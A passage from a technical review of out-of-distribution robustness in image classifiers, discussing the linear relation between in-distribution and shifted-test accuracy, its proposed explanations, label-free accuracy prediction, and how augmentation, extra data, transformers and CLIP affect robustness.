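where d measures how different the two distributions are. If d is 0.2, a model with 90% ID accuracy could have any OOD accuracy from 70% to 100%. Miller and colleagues instead conjecture that on shifts such as ImageNetV2, ordinary models trained only on the ID data stay within one percentage point of the line.

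The conjecture has to be restricted to trained models because exceptions are easy to construct. A model with 95% ID accuracy that lies exactly on the example line used earlier to illustrate ρ (w = 1, b = −0.6) has 91.2% OOD accuracy. If it instead guesses at random among 1,000 classes on half of the images, its ID and OOD accuracies fall to 47.6% and 45.7%. The line predicts only 33.2% OOD accuracy at that ID accuracy, so ρ rises from 0 to +12.5 points even though guessing made the model less accurate on both test sets.

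### Why the accuracies might form a line

*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) gives a simple possible explanation. Suppose every test set is a mixture of easy and hard images, and the new set has a larger share of hard ones. If a model's accuracy on the hard images is a straight-line function of its accuracy on the easy ones, then its overall accuracy on the new set is also a straight-line function of its overall accuracy on the original set.

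In an invented example, 20% of the images in the old set are hard, compared with 40% in the new one. One model gets 90% of easy images and 60% of hard ones right, and a better model gets 95% and 75%. Their accuracies are 84% and 91% on the old set, and 78% and 87% on the new one. The better model's lead grows from 7 points to 9 because it improves more on hard images, and the new set has more of them. This would account for slopes above one, such as the uncorrected slope for ImageNetV2. But the explanation assumes a regular relation between accuracy on easy images and accuracy on hard ones, which also needs explaining. The paper presents it only as an illustration.

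Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, base their explanation on the similarity of models' predictions. If two models with accuracies of 75% and 80% made unrelated mistakes, the weaker one would be right and the stronger one wrong on 15% of all images (0.75 × 0.20). Real models agree more often than that, so this share is smaller. In the extreme case it is zero, and each better model correctly classifies every image that the weaker ones do, plus some others. If those extra images are about as common in the new test set as in the old one, the difference in accuracy between the models stays about the same, and the accuracies on the two sets fall close to a line.

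This argument predicts a line unless the shift is large. Models lose 40 points or more on ObjectNet and still follow a line fairly closely, which is hard to reconcile with the argument. The bend on ImageNet-A shows why shared mistakes alone aren't enough to produce a line, since the filter removed the images that weaker models get right.

Miller and colleagues derive a line from a mathematical model with two equally common classes, +1 and −1. Each image is a list of d numbers. The classes have their centres at μ and −μ, and the images vary around them with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the numbers, with weights θ, and answers with its sign. Its ID accuracy is

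Φ(θ·μ/(‖θ‖σ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which the probit scale reverses. The shift replaces μ with αμ + βΔ and σ with γσ, where Δ is a random direction of length one. Substituting these gives

probit(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) × probit(ID accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) × θ·Δ/‖θ‖

Without the last term, this is a straight line with slope α/γ. The last term depends on the angle between the weights and the shift. In many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any weights chosen beforehand, so the term is only about 1/√d in size. With the values from their simulation (α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = 1 and d = 100,000) and σ = 1, a classifier with 90% ID accuracy should have about 81.5% OOD accuracy. At least 95% of random shifts would change that by no more than about 0.1 points. With only 100 dimensions, the change could be about 4 points.

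The theorem covers only linear classifiers, but in the simulation nearest neighbours and other non-linear methods followed the same line. The theorem predicts the position of real lines less well. The formula has no constant term, so the line must pass through 50% on both axes, which is chance level for two classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and the ImageNetV2 line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted predicts 38% OOD accuracy at 50% ID accuracy.

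The derivation also assumes that images vary equally in every direction, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values. This matters in an invented example where one classifier uses a direction in which images vary a lot and another uses a direction in which they vary little. "Equal noise" adds a variance of 1 in both directions, while "matched noise" adds half of each direction's variance.

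| Classifier | Distance from class centre to boundary | Standard deviation | ID accuracy (%) | With equal noise (%) | With matched noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the high-variance direction | 4 | 2 | 97.7 | 96.3 | 94.9 |
| Uses the low-variance direction | 1 | 0.5 | 97.7 | 81.4 | 94.9 |

Noise that is equally strong in every direction affects two classifiers with the same in-distribution (ID) accuracy differently, so no line could predict both of their accuracies under shift, whereas noise with the same covariance as the data affects them equally. Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. The linear fit between ID accuracy and accuracy under noise had an R² of only 0.44 with ordinary Gaussian noise, but 0.93 with noise that had the same covariance as the images. This is good evidence for the explanation, because they changed the noise as the theory suggested and the fit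 improved. They still can't explain why fog produces a close linear fit, or why every corruption gives a closer fit on ImageNet-C than on its CIFAR-10 counterpart.

### Shifts without a clear line

Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022), in *Models Out Of Line*, found that how well ID accuracy explains OOD accuracy depends on the frequency of the corruption. An image can be split into waves, with low frequencies for broad areas of light and dark and high frequencies for fine detail. The researchers tested CIFAR-10 networks after pruning, which removes some of a network's weights. For conventional pruning, averaged over three architectures, ID accuracy explained OOD accuracy well under changed brightness (R² of 0.96) and contrast (0.85), but less well under defocus blur (0.51), pixelation (0.44) and Gaussian noise (0.16). This fits the covariance explanation, because photographs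 have relatively little fine detail, so noise of equal strength at every frequency changes the high frequencies most.

Researchers have looked for properties of a model that predict its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy better than its in-distribution accuracy does. In one test, they gradually replaced an image's Fourier amplitudes with those of another image while keeping its phases, which hold most of the information about edges. They counted how many of 100 steps passed before the model changed its prediction. Measures of this kind explained the OOD accuracy of a group of CLIP-based models much better than ImageNet accuracy did, but no measure was consistently best across models and shifts.

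Among natural shifts, the clearest exception is Camelyon17, the set of tissue images on which models with 95% ID accuracy ranged from chance level to 95% at a new hospital. The hospitals differ in staining and imaging. Miller and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet did not tighten the relation, while strong data augmentation reduced the variation without removing it. They suspect that the variation arises partly because many images come from the same slides. Thousands of near-identical patches provide much less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated images, so a model that handles one slide badly can lose a lot of accuracy at once.

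In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney, Oh and colleagues found that higher ID accuracy can even come with lower OOD accuracy on Camelyon17. They took ten networks that differed only in their random starting point, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer for one to ten passes through the data. With ten random seeds for each setting, this gave 1,000 models. For nearly all of the ten networks, longer training raised ID accuracy slightly and lowered OOD accuracy.

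To cover a wider range of models, Teney and colleagues also trained 24 copies of the last layer together, with a penalty that pushed the copies to respond to different features. Among these models, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell. When they plotted only the ordinary models trained for ten passes, with all ten networks on one plot, the points formed a nearly vertical line and the inverse relation disappeared. They conclude that earlier studies missed such patterns because they tested too narrow a selection of models.

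The ordinary models differed very little in ID accuracy, so the evidence for a large trade-off comes mainly from the models trained with the penalty. But Teney and colleagues also found inverse relations, to different extents, on four of five other datasets without the penalty. One was Waterbirds, a partly artificial set in which the background, land or water, usually matches the bird's type. Choosing the training step with the highest ID accuracy can therefore select a model that does worse under shift.

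### Whether a clean line hides spurious cues

A spurious cue is a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but doesn't determine it, like the water around a sea turtle. A model that relies on such cues should do badly when the backgrounds change. Yet *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) used seven collections of datasets to compare ordinary training with methods designed for new kinds of data, and found that ordinary training, when carefully implemented, did as well as the best of them.

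Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the benchmarks are at fault. If gains in ID accuracy reliably improve OOD accuracy, they say, the new data lack the changes that make spurious cues harmful. According to an earlier paper by Salaudeen, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a test is suitable only if the cue's relation to the label reverses in the new data or becomes much less reliable.

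In an invented example, classifying an animal by its shape is right on 85% of pictures in every test set. Classifying it by the background is right on 95% of the ID pictures, 90% of the pictures in a mild shift and 30% of those in a reversed shift. The models differ only in how often they use the background instead of the shape.

| Share of pictures on which the model follows the background | ID accuracy (%) | Accuracy under the mild shift (%) | Accuracy under the reversed shift (%) |
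|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| 50% | 90 | 87.5 | 57.5 |
| 100% | 95 | 90 | 30 |

Under the mild shift, the model that relies entirely on the background is the most accurate, and all three models lie on a rising line. The problem appears only under the reversed shift, so a researcher who had only the mild test would recommend the model that performs worst when backgrounds change.

Accuracy on a shifted test set can closely follow ImageNet accuracy even if better models do worse on a minority of the pictures. In an invented example, a better model gains 12 points on 80% of the pictures and loses 15 on the rest, so its overall accuracy still rises by 6.6 points. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced OODSelect, a method that searches shifted test sets for groups of similar images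 on which higher ImageNet accuracy does not go with higher accuracy. It found such groups in widely used benchmarks. A search through many images may find some groups by chance, so it is important to check each group on models that were not used in the search.

As of October 2026, there seems to be no direct published reply to the misspecification argument. The best reply would be that a benchmark should match the changes expected when a model is used, whether or not accuracy still follows the linear trend under those changes. Satellite images from later years are a realistic test for a model that will classify next year's images, and accuracy on them follows the trend with an R² of 0.984. Choosing test sets because they break the trend would also select them by their results, much as adversarial filtering selects images by a model's errors. Miller and colleagues never claimed that accuracy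 follows a linear trend under every shift.

The argument also depends on how the models in the plot differ. In the example, they differ only in their use of the background. If they all followed the background equally often and differed only in how well they recognised shapes, they would form a rising line even under the reversed shift. ObjectNet may be a real example of this, because its randomly chosen rooms make the background a much less reliable cue, yet the standard models still follow a line.

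Salaudeen and colleagues are therefore right that a close linear relationship between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift is no evidence that models avoid spurious cues. It also doesn't prove that the test lacks harmful changes, because all the models may rely on the same cues to a similar extent. Testing whether models rely on a particular cue requires a separate score for pictures in which relying on that cue leads to the wrong answer.

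### Photographs from other parts of the world

A close fit also doesn't mean that a gain on ImageNet brings a large gain elsewhere, because r² measures how close the models are to the line and the slope measures how much of a gain carries over. The difference matters for Dollar Street, a set of pictures of household objects from homes with different incomes around the world, and for GeoDE, another geographically diverse collection.

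*Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023) compares progress on GeoDE and Dollar Street with progress on the usual shifted test sets as ImageNet accuracy rises. Accuracy improved by 62.75% on average on the usual sets, 33.5% on GeoDE and 18.9% on Dollar Street. The paper concludes that progress has been about 2.5 times as fast on the usual sets as on geographic shifts. This comparison depends partly on starting accuracy, because a test on which older models scored very low leaves more room for improvement. But the gap appears on both geographic sets, which have different classes and were collected differently.

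Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, tested 27 ImageNet models on 1,600 Dollar Street images to compare accuracy across household incomes. Models that scored higher on the paper's predictor of OOD accuracy tended to have a larger accuracy gap, in percentage points, between richer and poorer homes (rank correlation 0.75). The relative gap showed no significant trend. Better models thus seem to improve accuracy for both groups, but by more points for the richer one, so an average over all homes would hide part of the difference.

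### Predicting OOD accuracy without labels

If the line is known, a new model's OOD accuracy can be predicted from its ID accuracy. Fitting the line normally requires labelled OOD images, which are expensive. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) estimates it without OOD labels by using agreement, the share of images on which two models give the same answer. Across many neural networks and shifts, the paper finds that wherever accuracy on the two test sets follows a line, agreement does too, with nearly the same slope and intercept.

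1. Measure each model's accuracy on labelled ID images.
2. Measure how often each pair of models agrees on the ID images and on the unlabelled new ones.
3. Fit a probit line to the pairs. If they don't lie close to one, stop.
4. Use that line's slope and intercept to convert each model's ID accuracy into a predicted OOD accuracy.

In an invented example, pairs of models that agree on 75% of the ID images agree on 62% of the OOD images, and pairs that agree on 90% of the ID images agree on 80% of the OOD images. On probit-scaled axes, the line through these two points has a slope of 0.88 and an intercept of −0.29. It predicts an OOD accuracy of about 73% for a model with 85% ID accuracy.

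*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten prediction methods on 29 shifted datasets. It scored each method by the rank correlation between predicted and actual performance, which is 1 when the method ranks the models perfectly. The table compares the agreement method with two others, ATC and neighbourhood invariance. ATC counts the images on which a model's confidence exceeds a threshold set on ID data. Neighbourhood invariance checks whether a model's answer stays the same when an image is altered slightly.

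| Test set | Agreement | ATC | Neighbourhood invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.845 |
| ObjectNet | 0.973 | 0.794 | 0.875 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.926 | 0.742 | 0.859 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.838 | 0.961 | 0.846 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.197 | 0.503 | 0.818 |
| Camelyon17 | −0.637 | 0.296 | −0.513 |

Agreement between models is most useful for ranking them where accuracy follows a clear linear trend, but it is least needed there. Ranking models by their ImageNet accuracy would nearly reproduce their ranking on ImageNetV2. A prediction would be more useful on Camelyon17, but there the ranking by agreement is closer to the reverse of the true one. Two models that misread a new hospital's stain in the same way agree even though both are wrong. A rank correlation also doesn't show whether the predicted accuracies are right.

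Mahbub and Biswas try to rank models without any images from the new source. They compare a model's output probabilities for pairs of ID images:

STAMP = 1 − SV/AV

SV is the average squared distance between a model's outputs for two images of the same class, and AV is the average for two images of different classes. A model scores close to 1 if it gives similar outputs within each class and different outputs across classes. For the 27 ImageNet models, the score's rank correlation with OOD accuracy was 0.984 on ObjectNet, 0.940 on Dollar Street and at least 0.905 on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C. After controlling for ImageNet accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.662 to 0.949, so the score seems to add information beyond ImageNet accuracy.

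The medical results give less reason to use the score. For 44 chest X-ray models tested on data from three other sources, its rank correlations were between 0.844 and 0.855, slightly lower than the 0.861 to 0.887 for the models' ordinary ID scores. The method comes from a September 2026 preprint, and a ranking of 27 models could change if different models were selected, so it needs testing on other models before anyone relies on it.

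Predicting the result on one shifted test set from the result on another is also risky. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) studied this in language models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At many points during training, they measured accuracy on one ID test set and seven OOD sets. They then took the difference between each measured OOD accuracy and the one predicted from ID accuracy, much as one does to compute ρ, and correlated these differences between OOD sets.

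Some pairs of test sets had positive correlations and others negative ones, and the sign for a given pair could differ between models. Larger models did not show a more consistent pattern. These results come from one language task and training sets of at most 128 examples, so they may not apply to image classifiers. Researchers could repeat the calculation with published ImageNet results to see whether models with a high ρ on ObjectNet also have a high ρ on ImageNetV2.

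## Testing whether a training method adds robustness

A new training method often raises accuracy on a shifted test set, but so does almost anything that raises ImageNet accuracy. Showing that the method itself adds robustness requires comparing its accuracy on the shifted set with the baseline line (ρ) and with the accuracy of the same network trained without the method (τ). Taori and colleagues did this in 2020 for most of the methods then available, and their procedure is worth copying.

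### The 2020 testbed

The testbed scores 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions, which took about a billion predictions. The paper divides the models into 78 standard ones, 86 with a robustness intervention and 30 trained on much more data than ImageNet. These add up to 194 because the paper's full list labels ten more models as standard, 88 in all.

The interventions include adversarial training, data augmentation and architectural changes, such as filters that make a network less sensitive to small movements of the image. The test conditions include seven natural shifts, 38 corruptions at five severities, stylised images and adversarial attacks.

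Someone testing a single method can do the same on a smaller scale by training one architecture with and without the method and computing ρ and τ on several natural shifts. Several are needed because a gain on one shift may not appear on another.

### Results on new photographs

The table shows some of the ResNet-50 versions in the testbed. The third column averages accuracy over all the corruptions.

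| Training | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Accuracy on corruptions (%) | ρ on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 41.6 | −0.77 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 44.7 | −1.10 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 50.8 | −0.53 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7 | 53.9 | +0.73 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 75.8 | 58.3 | −0.08 |
| Photographs plus stylised copies | 74.6 | 47.9 | +0.55 |
| Adversarial training | 62.4 | 32.4 | +0.53 |
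| Pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 80.4 | 52.2 | −0.63 |

DeepAugment with AugMix raises accuracy on corrupted images by almost 17 points but leaves ρ on ImageNetV2 near zero. DeepAugment alone has the highest ρ in the table, but GoogLeNet has a ρ of +1.01 without any intervention. The adversarially trained network also has a positive ρ, but according to the line fitted by Andreassen and colleagues, it would score only about 50% on ImageNetV2, 13 points less than the ordinary network.

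The ordinary ResNet-50 is below the line, so a method's ρ should be compared with the unmodified network's ρ as well as with zero. DeepAugment's ρ is 1.5 points higher than this ResNet-50's and 1.1 points higher than that of the testbed's other ordinary ResNet-50, whose ρ is −0.36.

Among models more accurate than ResNet-50, some of those trained on more data have the clearest positive values of ρ. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes has a ρ of +2.1, and several ResNeXt models trained on a billion Instagram pictures have about +1.5. EfficientNet-L2 has +1.1, which means its accuracy drops by 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6.

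Even the best of these results is weaker than it looks. The ResNet-152 with 11,000 classes is 76.2% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 78.3% for the ordinary version. Its accuracy on ImageNetV2 works out to about 66.3%, slightly below the ordinary version's 67.0%, so its τ is probably negative. The evidence of added robustness is stronger for the Instagram models. The smallest reaches 82.7% on ImageNet with a ρ of +1.59, while the same architecture trained only on ImageNet reaches 79.3% with a ρ of −0.34.

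More data did not always help. A ResNet-101 trained on JFT-300M, Google's internal collection of 300 million images, has a ρ of −0.23.

### Steadier answers on video frames

ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust test whether a classifier gives the same answer on nearly identical pictures. Each item is a video frame, called the anchor, with up to 20 neighbouring frames that people see as similar to it. The horizontal axis of the scatter plot shows accuracy on the anchors alone. The vertical axis shows the share of items for which the model classifies every frame correctly.

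Adversarial training suits this test because it teaches a network to ignore small changes. For each training picture x with label y, a program searches for the pixel change δ, within a size limit ε, that increases the network's loss (its training error) the most. It then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss on the changed picture:

minimise over θ the average of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y)]

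Across all the adversarially trained models, ρ averages +6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and +4.9 on YTBB-Robust. But for the ResNet-50 versions, which can be compared with an ordinary ResNet-50, τ averages −8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and −0.7 on YTBB-Robust.

As with method A in the earlier invented table, the positive ρ does not make up for the lost accuracy.

EfficientNet-L2 avoids this trade-off. It is highly accurate and has ρ values of +2.4 and +7.4 on the two sets. Taori and colleagues suggest that its self-training, in which a network learns from model-generated labels, may be a reason.

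Some simple augmentations also improved robustness on YTBB-Robust's anchor frames. Training a ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed images gave a ρ of +5.4 and a τ of +6.3, and training on images with Gaussian noise gave +3.6 and +4.0. With 2,530 test images, chance alone is unlikely to produce a six-point gain. Online videos are heavily compressed, so the JPEG-compressed training images may have resembled the test images. The same network has a ρ of −0.21 on ImageNetV2.

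### Whether synthetic robustness predicts natural robustness

If robustness to corruptions or attacks predicted robustness to new photographs, researchers could avoid the expense of collecting those photographs. Taori and colleagues tested whether it does by correlating the two kinds of robustness across models, excluding the standard ones.

| Natural shift | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to adversarial attacks |
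|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchors only | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, anchors only | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.35 | 0.30 |

A correlation of 0.24 means that robustness to corruptions explains about 6% of the variation in ρ on ImageNetV2. This figure is low partly because ρ varies so little. Nearly all the models have a ρ between −1.4 and +2.1, and much of that spread is ordinary scatter around the line, which no other measurement could predict. The low correlation is therefore good evidence that corruption training does not produce a large ρ on ImageNetV2, but weaker evidence that the two kinds of robustness are unrelated.

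Some single corruptions predict ρ on ImageNetV2 better. The correlation, computed with the compressed files, is 0.56 for changes in brightness and 0.55 for changes in colour saturation. But networks trained on those two corruptions have a ρ of −0.28 and −0.27, hardly different from an ordinary ResNet-50, so improving performance on these corruptions did not improve ρ.

Correlations of this kind can also be misleading if they ignore standard accuracy. Earlier research found a correlation of nearly 0.95 between accuracy on colour changes and steadiness on video. After correcting for standard accuracy and using more carefully cleaned videos, Taori and colleagues found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.5. One of their networks, trained with saturation changes, lost 1 point of accuracy when saturation was altered, while an ordinary network lost 12. On video frames, it lost 18 points and the ordinary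 network lost 19.

### More images or more classes

Extra training data can add more images, more classes and images from different sources, so results from models trained on it don't show which of these matters. Taori and colleagues tested the effect of the number of images and classes by removing data from ImageNet. They trained models on a half, a quarter and so on down to 1/32 of the training set, or about 40,000 images. They also trained models on 500, 250 and 125 of the classes, and tested every model on the same 125 classes.

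Training on less data lowered accuracy but left ρ on ImageNetV2 unchanged. This agrees with the CIFAR-10 results of Miller and colleagues, whose networks also stayed on the line when trained on random subsets. These findings suggest that the source or variety of the extra images matters more than their number, as does the JFT-300M result.

Every subset was smaller than ImageNet, so the experiment can't rule out that size affects robustness in much larger datasets. Taori and colleagues note that extra images might begin to add robustness only once accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures is close to its limit.

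### The case for augmentation

Hendrycks and colleagues argued in *The Many Faces of Robustness* that the conclusion about interventions was too pessimistic. Their main evidence comes from ImageNet-R and DeepAugment, an augmentation method they introduced in the same paper.

DeepAugment passes each training image through an image-to-image network, such as one built for compression or sharpening, and randomly alters that network, for instance by setting some weights to zero or reversing their sign. The output still shows the same object, but with strange colours, smears or patterns. The classifier trains on the original images and two sets of distorted copies, each made with a different network. AugMix instead mixes simple operations, such as shifting the image or reducing its number of colours.

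The table gives their results for ResNet-50, with both accuracies covering the same 200 classes.

| Training | ImageNet photographs (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1 | 36.1 | 56.0 |
| Pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 93.0 | 37.2 | 55.8 |
| Speckle noise | 91.9 | 37.9 | 54.0 |
| Style transfer | 91.1 | 41.5 | 49.6 |
| AugMix | 92.9 | 41.1 | 51.8 |
| DeepAugment | 92.5 | 42.2 | 50.3 |
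| DeepAugment + AugMix | 92.0 | 46.8 | 45.2 |
| Adversarial training | 74.9 | 31.4 | 43.5 |

DeepAugment with AugMix raises accuracy on the renditions by 10.7 points with almost no loss of accuracy on photographs. Adversarial training is another case of negative τ, since its accuracy on renditions is 4.7 points below the ordinary network's. Its gap is the smallest in the table only because its accuracy on photographs fell so far.

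Taori and colleagues confirmed the gain when they added ImageNet-R to their testbed. DeepAugment with AugMix has a ρ of +10.2 for ResNet-50 and +11.2 for the larger ResNeXt-101. They also found that some adversarially trained models do better than the one in the table, including one that filters noise out of its internal activations and has a ρ of +22.7 and a τ of +5.7. The most accurate model trained without extra data, an EfficientNet that used the adversarial method AdvProp, scored 57.8% on ImageNet-R, with a ρ of +7.5.

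Augmentation also reduced error on 1,000 real blurry photographs from Flickr. Every kind of intervention that improved results on ImageNet-C also improved results on these photographs, and DeepAugment with AugMix had the lowest error.

Training methods added little or no robustness on two other sets of photographs that Hendrycks and colleagues tested. They trained networks to recognise types of shop from North American street photographs and tested them on shopfronts in France. An ordinary ResNet-50 had an error rate of 27.2% on the North American photographs and 56.7% on the French ones. AugMix reduced the French error only to 55.4%, and DeepAugment increased it to 59.1%. On clothing photographs with changed zoom, viewpoint or size, the best method raised the average score by 3.2 points, the same gain as on unshifted photographs.

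The two papers disagree less than their summaries suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues are right that augmentation can help with a natural shift, and the testbed results support this. But they also report that no method helped on every shift, which is consistent with the finding of little or no gain on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet.

### Why drawings respond and photographs do not

Hendrycks and colleagues explain the difference by texture. Distorting the training pictures makes texture a less reliable guide to the class, so the network has to rely more on shape, which drawings preserve. New photographs have the same textures as the old ones. ImageNetV2 is hard largely because its pictures are less obvious examples of their classes, and French shopfronts have different architecture, so making texture less useful doesn't solve either problem.

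The results for style transfer, the technique behind Stylized-ImageNet, support this explanation. Style transfer raised accuracy on renditions by 5.4 points but slightly lowered accuracy on photographs. Adversarial training may help for a similar reason, since a network that ignores small pixel changes probably relies less on fine texture. However, Taori and colleagues leave the cause open.

A simpler explanation may be that the augmentations help because they resemble the test images, as Mintun and colleagues found with ImageNet-C, without making the network better at recognising shapes in general. Style transfer can make a photograph look like a painting, and ImageNet-R contains paintings. Reducing the number of colours makes a photograph look a little like a cartoon. Scoring each style separately would help to tell these explanations apart. If the network has become better at recognising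 shapes, style transfer should help with embroidery and toys as well as paintings.

The size of the drop also affects the comparison. An ordinary ResNet-50 loses 56 points on ImageNet-R but only 12.8 on ImageNetV2, so there is much less to recover on ImageNetV2. DeepAugment with AugMix closes about a fifth of the gap on ImageNet-R. Closing a fifth of the gap on ImageNetV2 would recover about 2.5 points, but ρ rose by only 0.7, so the smaller drop explains only part of the difference between the two gains.

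Results for models trained on extra data need similar care. Some models trained on Instagram or JFT-300M do far better on ImageNet-R than models trained with any augmentation, with a ρ of up to +29.1. But Instagram has plenty of drawings, which ImageNet's creators tried to exclude, so the gain may come partly from having seen drawings in training. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which also consists mostly of photographs, added only 1.1 points in the table.

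### Transformers and newer training recipes

The 2020 testbed contains no vision transformers. Their later reputation for robustness partly reflects how researchers tested them. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) notes that early studies often compared large transformers, pretrained on a lot of data, with smaller convolutional networks. It also cites a comparison in which transformers scored 28.1% on ImageNet-A and similar convolutional models scored 6.5%. Those convolutional models belong to the ResNet family, and ImageNet-A's pictures were chosen because ResNet models misclassified them, so the test favours the transformers.

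Researchers can address this by giving both designs the same training, but the result then depends on which training they choose. *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) describes a 2021 experiment in which Bai and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with the augmentation and optimiser normally used for transformers. The ResNet-50 became as resistant to adversarial attacks as a transformer of similar size. The transformer still did better on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and stylised pictures, which Bai and colleagues attributed to its self-attention, which lets each part of a picture draw on information from every other part.

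Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Robust ART*, trained 49 architectures with one common recipe and got a different ranking. Convolutional networks did best overall on a group of tests that included ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A. The convolutional ResNeXt-101 came first on ImageNet-C, but it was also the most accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures, and the mCE does not correct for that. The transformer Swin-B came first on ImageNet-A, although it was only fifth on ImageNet. A shared recipe can still suit one design better than another, so it is safer to train each design with several recipes.

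More recent results suggest that a model's training recipe can matter as much as its design. Dünkel and colleagues tested models on the generated images of CNS-Bench. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, was more robust than an older vision transformer of similar size. DeiT3, a transformer with a newer training recipe, was more robust than ConvNeXt, even though ConvNeXt was more accurate on unshifted images. VMamba, which processes the image as a sequence without self-attention, did better than both types at similar ImageNet accuracy. General accuracy does not easily explain these differences, but they come from generated images and may not hold for new photographs.

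*ForAug* (2025) places objects on new backgrounds during training and tests the method with ten models and five existing augmentation recipes, repeating each run three times. The method generally improved accuracy under shift, but it also raised ImageNet accuracy in many cases, so part of the improvement may be what the higher ImageNet accuracy would predict. For small models, the gain in ImageNet accuracy shrank when the existing recipe was already strong, which is a good reason to test a new method on top of a modern recipe instead of a plain one.

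*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) found that adding AugMix to DeepAugment or to style augmentation consistently gave a notable gain. It also conjectures why adversarial training fails under large shifts. A model should be more robust if its loss stays low over a wide region around its trained weights, and adversarial training may produce a region just wide enough for tiny pixel changes. If so, combining it with an augmentation that changes pictures more strongly should help.

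Small experiments need care with class coverage. Ponnock trained transformers on 100 ImageNet classes, of which ImageNet-A covers only 15 and ImageNet-R 19. If those 15 classes are of average size, they contain about 560 ImageNet-A pictures, and chance can move an accuracy of 50% by about four points either way, which is more than most of the gains researchers look for. Ponnock also specified the two main measures in the analysis code before training any model, which is a safeguard worth copying.

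Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, set a much higher standard than a positive ρ. They looked for models with at least 75% ImageNet accuracy that kept, on average, at least 90% of it under natural shifts. Of more than 200 models, only three met this standard, and all three were trained on images paired with text. EfficientNet-L2 kept 80.7% of its accuracy, and SEER, trained on a billion images without text, kept 67.8%. Both were more accurate on ImageNet than any of the three that passed, so low ImageNet accuracy, which tends to reduce this ratio, does not explain why they fell short.

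## The robustness reported for CLIP and where it comes from

Radford and colleagues argued in 2021 that models trained on image–text pairs are an exception to the usual trend. They tested two models with the same ImageNet accuracy, their best zero-shot CLIP model and a ResNet-101, on five natural distribution shifts.

| Test set | ResNet-101 (%) | Zero-shot CLIP (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
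| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3 | 70.1 | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 | 51.2 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 | 35.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.1 | 74.4 |

Any baseline predicts the same OOD accuracy for two models with the same ID accuracy, so each gain is also the difference between the two models' ρ. On ImageNetV2, the line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted predicts 64.2%, which gives ResNet-101 a ρ of +0.1 and CLIP a ρ of +5.9. This 5.8-point gain is the smallest in the table, but the best high-accuracy models in the 2020 testbed had reached a ρ of only about +2.

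CLIP's largest gain over ResNet-101, 74 points on ImageNet-A, is the least informative because ResNet-101 is a deeper version of the ResNet-50s used to filter that test set. CLIP's lead over the transformer DeiT-base on the same test set would be 49 points. Without ImageNet-A, CLIP's average gain over ResNet-101 falls from 41 points to 33.

The two models also have matching accuracy only across all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Their accuracy may differ on ImageNet photographs from the 200 classes in ImageNet-R or the 113 in ObjectNet, though probably not by enough to explain gains of 40 or 50 points.

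The advantage does not extend to every kind of change. Wang, Jia and colleagues found that CLIP models had a higher ρ than standard models on natural shifts, but generally no advantage on the other tests in their benchmark. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) tested 84 zero-shot CLIP models on ImageNet-X, which labels ImageNet's validation photographs by what is unusual about them. Relative to their overall accuracy, the CLIP models did better than other models on six of ten factors, including colour, texture and size, but worse on unusual poses and partly visible objects. ObjectNet's photographs show objects at odd angles, so better handling of rotation may explain little of CLIP's 40-point gain there.

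### Candidate causes

CLIP differs from a standard ResNet-101 in several ways at once, and each could explain the gains:

- **Data size.** CLIP trained on 400 million pairs, ResNet-101 on 1.28 million images.
- **Data diversity.** CLIP's images come from all over the web and aren't limited to clear photographs of 1,000 classes.
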